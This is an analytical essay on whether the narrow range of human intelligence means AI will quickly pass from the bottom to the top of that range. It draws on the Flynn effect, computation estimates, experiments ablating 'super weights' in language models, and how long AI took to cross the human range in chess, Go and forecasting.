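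Schooling explains less of the gap between people of the same generation. Suppose two people born in the same year have IQs of 70 and 130, and the second spent eight more years in education. At 2 points per year, the extra schooling accounts for 16 of the 60 points. The difference in ability would also have caused much of the difference in schooling. Deary and colleagues report correlations as high as 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national exam results at 16, and describe the effect of education on intelligence as small.

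### How small advantages can grow

The size of the Flynn effect seems to conflict with the high heritability of adult intelligence. If genes account for 75% of the variance in IQ and the environment for 25%, one SD of environmental quality is worth 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. The typical environment would have to improve by 2 SDs to raise the average by 15 points. The average child would then have to grow up in better conditions than 98% of children did 50 years earlier, which is hard to believe.

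In 2001 the economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in which people's abilities shape their environment, which then shapes their abilities. For example, a boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys basketball more, so he practises more, makes the team and gets a coach. A small physical advantage leads to a large difference in skill. His identical twin would probably have the same experience, even in another town, so a twin study would credit the whole difference to their genes.

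In a simplified version of their model, a person's score, measured from the original average, is

x = G + U + m × x + n × X,

where G is the direct effect of genes, U is the effect of outside influences, and X is the average score in the population. The number m is how much people's surroundings improve with their own ability, and n is how much they improve with everyone else's. Able classmates and colleagues make conversations, lessons and jobs more demanding, so one person's improvement helps others to improve.

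Two people in the same population share X, so if their direct genetic effects differ by d points and the outside influences are equal, their scores differ by d / (1 − m). But when an outside influence raises everyone by U points, the average eventually rises by U / (1 − m − n). With m at 0.5 and n at 0.3, a 5-point genetic difference between two people becomes a 10-point difference in their scores, while a 3-point improvement for everyone eventually raises the average by 15 points. A modest change in schools, jobs or leisure could therefore cause a Flynn effect even though genetic differences explain most of the variation within each generation.

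Chance influences on one person, such as a good teacher, usually last a year or two, whereas genes have the same effect every year. The model can therefore explain why heritability rises with age, as people gain more control over their surroundings. It also predicts that the benefits of a temporary programme will fade after it ends.

But with suitable values of m and n, the model can fit almost any rise, and Pietschnig and Voracek noted in 2015 that nobody had direct evidence for its social part. The model does show that "genetic" and "learned" aren't mutually exclusive, because a genetic advantage can lead a person to learn more.

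### Gaps between generations and gaps within one

Even if learning caused the whole Flynn effect, it might cause few of the differences between people born in the same year. A gardener might sow a mixed packet of seeds in poor soil one year and another packet of the same mixture in rich soil the next. The plants in each bed share the same soil, so they differ in height because of their genes. The second year's plants are taller on average because their soil is richer.

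Average human height, for example, rose by many centimetres in the twentieth century, mostly because of better food and health, yet most of the difference in height between adults in a rich country is genetic. Deary and colleagues say Flynn made it clear that rising scores don't change the heritability of intelligence within a generation.

In the Norwegian data on brothers, the average score rose by less than 3 points in 13 years. But if brothers' scores correlate at about 0.5, two brothers differ by 12 points on average, although they have the same parents and were often born only a few years apart. Whatever raised the whole generation's scores can explain only a small part of the difference between brothers.

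The gaps also differ in practical meaning. At 2.8 points per decade, the average person of 1913 would score about 72 on the norms of 2013, close to the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Many people who score 72 today need help with complicated everyday tasks such as managing money, but the average adult of 1913 ran a household or a farm without it.

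## Whether the argument carries over to AI

Step 4 of the narrow-range argument is the prediction that an AI which reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. The two main groups of critics both reject the reasoning that leads to this prediction, but they have different reasons to doubt the prediction itself, and one group has some reason to accept it.

According to the damage reply, the gap between people comes from faults in a good design, so it doesn't show how long AI developers will need. According to the large-effects reply, a slightly different brain can be far more able. Human performance then varies widely even though the physical differences are small, and a machine might cross the human range after a few small changes. Someone can therefore reject step 3, the claim that people are close in ability, and still expect AI to cross that range quickly.

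### Einstein and the physics professors

The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* applies this reasoning to the top of the range. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained the jittering of tiny particles in liquids and introduced special relativity. According to the essay, he was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, but a small advantage at this level lets a person achieve far more. His brain didn't need three times as much training as a physics professor's. An AI near Einstein's level might also improve sharply after small changes to its settings, even if it did no work on its own design.

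One commenter objected that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. If one physicist needs ten years to solve a problem and a rival needs eleven, the first gets all the credit for being 10% faster. This makes achievements a poor measure of ability, though the objection doesn't fit Einstein's idea of light quanta very well. Most physicists still rejected the idea years after he published it, so his rivals can't have been close behind.

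Another commenter suggested that evolution never tuned people for abstract physics, so a lucky change of settings could help one person a lot. Developers deliberately tune AI models for mathematics and science, so they have probably already found many of the equivalent gains. That seems to me the better objection.

A small change can also be hard to find. Suppose a developer can move each of a model's 100 settings up or down. If the settings act independently, the developer can work out which way to move them all with 100 experiments. If they interact, there are about 10^30 combinations to consider. The effects of genetic differences between people mostly add together, which suggests that they act independently, but nobody has shown that the same is true of the settings of a large AI model.

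### How much computation the human range is worth

If small physical changes are enough, we can try to estimate how small. tickybob estimated that the most able of 10 billion people has about 6 times the median person's equivalent neurons, and converted this into 36 times the computation. Squaring the 6 makes sense because a language model with six times as many parameters also needs about six times as much training text to make good use of them. A 36-fold increase is slightly less than the increase from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. tickybob concluded that AI would take a few years at most to go from human level to superintelligence.

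But this estimate relies on a normal curve that gives some people a negative number of neurons, so the curve is wrong at the bottom of the human range, where step 4 begins.

A log-normal curve avoids this. To keep the same relative spread (17% / √0.05, or 76%), the logarithm of neuron number needs an SD of

√ln(1 + 0.76²) ≈ 0.675.

The most able person then has e^(6.5 × 0.675), or about 80, times the median number of equivalent neurons. Squaring this gives about 6,500 times the computation, instead of 36 times. On the same log-normal curve, a person 3 SDs above the median has 57 times as many equivalent neurons as a person 3 SDs below it, which corresponds to about 3,300 times the computation.

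tickybob thought the conclusion didn't depend much on the share of variance that brain size explains. That is roughly true for the normal curve but not for the log-normal one. The last row of this table uses the UK Biobank figures for brain volume:

| SD of neuron number or volume | Variance in scores explained | Computation, normal curve | Computation, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 36 times | 6,500 times |
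| 17% | 15% | 15 times | 230 times |
| 9.5% | 7.6% | 10 times | 78 times |

If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a 36-fold increase would take 2.6 years and a 6,500-fold increase 6.3 years. The correction therefore makes the crossing slower, but it would still take years rather than decades.

I wouldn't rely on any of these numbers. They depend on the whole correlation between brain size and test scores being causal, which is doubtful. Squaring is also only valid if more able people get more training in proportion to their extra neurons, but everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A commenter also pointed out that a language model has the same number of parameters before and after training, although its abilities go from nothing to very high. If brains are similar, most of the human range comes from differences in connections, and the number of neurons is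 the wrong measure.

An estimate based on AI models themselves avoids some of these problems. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams where the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 did about 1 SD better and had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. This gives roughly 1 SD per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 3 SDs below the human average to 3 SDs above it would take a millionfold increase, about 300 times the log-normal estimate for the same distance.

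A millionfold increase takes ten years if effective compute quadruples each year, and six if it grows tenfold each year. But the estimate comes from one pair of models, and Redwood Research warns of "big error bars". Exam scores also depend on knowledge, which a model can learn from its training text much more easily than a student can from a few years of classes.

### One architecture, many levels of ability

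The narrow-range argument is about people, who share a brain design. Most language models also share a design, the transformer, which passes text through a stack of similar layers. Their scores show how much ability can vary within a single architecture.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested ten such models on school science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. OLMo-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 61%, and the larger OLMo-7B scored 73%. But Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 77% and Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 82%, though both are much smaller than OLMo-7B. Differences in training evidently mattered more here than a severalfold difference in size.

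An untrained copy of any of these models would do no better than guessing, so models with the same architecture can range from having no ability to scoring well. The inference in the first three steps, from people's similar brains to similar intelligence, is no safer.

The result gives some reason to doubt that AI will cross the human range slowly. Developers got from 61% to 82% without inventing a new kind of network. If a machine at the bottom of the human range already has a workable architecture, more data, better data and more computation may be enough to take it to the top.

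But these models don't show that tiny physical differences have large effects. The largest of the four just mentioned has more than five times as many parameters as the smallest, and companies train their models on very different text. Human brains vary about twofold in size, and the difference between any two people's experiences is smaller than the difference between a trained and an untrained model.

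### Removing a single parameter

To see what a tiny difference between AI models can do, we have to look at what happens when a model is damaged. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion parameters to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and it could no longer write sensible text. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other parameters, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

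The critical parameter is in an early layer, where it multiplies a signal that is already strong. The resulting very large value passes through the remaining layers almost unchanged and helps make filler words less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the parameter, the most likely word was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues restored the large value but left the parameter at zero, accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the parameter must affect the model in other ways too.

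They also tried strengthening the parameter, up to three times its original value. Some settings improved accuracy, but only very slightly. It is thus very easy to damage the model by changing this parameter and very hard to improve it, which is the pattern Mitchell expected in the genetics of intelligence.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the same kind of weakness in the artificial neurons of 21 models. They added noise to the input, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and switched off the highest-ranked ones in order. Switching off three neurons destroyed the ability to use language in a model with 72 billion parameters and over 1.1 billion neurons.

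Turning off three critical neurons made a model with 70 billion parameters collapse suddenly. When asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of the neurons off, 46% with two off, and 0.0005% with all three off. Damage to people's genes doesn't usually combine like this, since the effects of missing genes on IQ roughly add up. Older people can also lose many neurons without losing their language.

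Damage to AI models is therefore a poor analogy for the ordinary human range, in which intelligence varies smoothly. It is closer to the rare single-gene conditions, where one fault does enormous harm. Beren wondered what random damage to AI models would do. These results suggest that most individual faults would do almost nothing and a few would be catastrophic, though none of the experiments used entirely random targets.

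In a follow-up, Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models by removing between one and six of the parameters that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, removing the two largest parameters from the same type of layer had no effect, so they conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in two models from the Llama 3.2 family, which also includes at least one of the unaffected models. More likely, the unaffected models do have critical parts, and choosing the largest parameters is a bad way to find them.

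The follow-up also tested whether training the critical parameters improves a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked candidates for critical parameters and froze the rest of the model. OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, whether they trained 100 parameters or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once. So changing the small part of a system that does the most harm if it breaks may be the wrong way to improve the system, even when an engineer can identify that part.

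### Is a weak model a broken one?

The damaged Llama-7B is a real version of Grace's broken rocket car. Anyone who has the missing number can put it back and immediately double the model's accuracy from 35% to 70%. A developer who has trained a new model from scratch to the same 35% has no missing number to restore. The two models have equal scores but need very different amounts of engineering effort to reach 70%, as Grace's argument requires.

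A poorly trained model, however, fits neither of Grace's two cases. It isn't a good model with a fault, because the missing knowledge was never there, nor is it a bad design, since more training might make it excellent without any change to its architecture. The developer knows to train it further, though that may cost far more than everything done so far. In 2015 Grace thought it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken copies, but since then it has been common for them to have a good design and only undertrained copies.

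Some improvements require only a small change to a model. A method called LoRA leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small set of additional numbers that adjust whole layers at once. Subramanian and colleagues used about 2 million such numbers, equal to 0.16% of OLMo-1B's parameters, to raise the model's score from 61% to 67%. They trained it on about 2,250 questions of the same kind, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Still, the small adjustment probably brought out abilities the model already had.

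This weakens the damage reply as an argument for slow progress, but it doesn't restore the original argument, because developers learned all this by training AI models and none of it follows from the similarity of human brains.

### How long AI took to cross the range

We can also compare step 4 with history. If "soon" has its everyday meaning, step 4 implies that AI should spend much less time inside the human range than it took to get there.

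In chess the opposite happened. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers reached the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, and then took about 49 years to become superhuman. Beginners have a rating of around 800, and the highest rating any person has achieved is 2,882, so chess programs gained an average of about 42 points a year. The other figures from AI Impacts (2020) vary a great deal:

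| Task | Distance covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Sorting images in the ImageNet collection | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts concluded from an earlier version of this evidence that the human range is not narrow. But it noted that most of its examples were board games, and that general intelligence might behave differently because training affects it less. Chess champions have studied the game for many years, so part of the gap between them and beginners comes from practice rather than intelligence.

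Forecasting is a more recent case and involves broader knowledge. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. It scores the ten best bots as a team against a team of ten professionals. If the event happens, Metaculus calculates

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the right answer a 50% chance, the bots gave it only 41%. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, which could easily differ from zero by chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, compared with nine in the spring.

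The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that, on a separate test, AI had probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison used human forecasts from 2024.

AI went from clearly worse than professionals to about level with them in roughly a year. This looks much more like step 4 than chess does, but it covers only the last part of the range, and the scores don't show when bots overtook an ordinary person. Progress also wasn't steady. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in late 2024, then fell to −17.7 and −20.03 before recovering, though the margins of error were wide enough for much of that dip to be luck. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI also crossed the top of the range quickly, going from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in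 only two or three years, but AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole human range took at least a decade.

### Why a fast crossing doesn't prove the premise

Even if AI crossed the whole human range in a year on every new task, this wouldn't show that it did so because human brains are similar. Bostrom's formula implies that developers could also cross a wide range quickly if progress within it were easy or if they put in enough effort.

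The effort that goes into building these programs has certainly changed. For most of the history of computer chess, small teams wrote programs that could only play chess. The makers of forecasting bots, many of them hobbyists, start with general models that large companies have already trained at great expense. In the spring 2026 tournament, all of the top ten bot makers who answered a survey about their methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. Better software around the models also helped. The best bot that used a simple prompt and could not plan its own research came second in spring 2025 but eighteenth a year later.

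Differences between tasks are even harder to explain with the narrow-range argument. AI took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and three years in sorting images. The people who do these tasks have the same kind of brain, and that brain hardly changed while AI was catching up. If the similarity of human brains made the crossing quick, it should have been quick in both cases. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tasks, from how much people can improve at them with practice, and from the machines.
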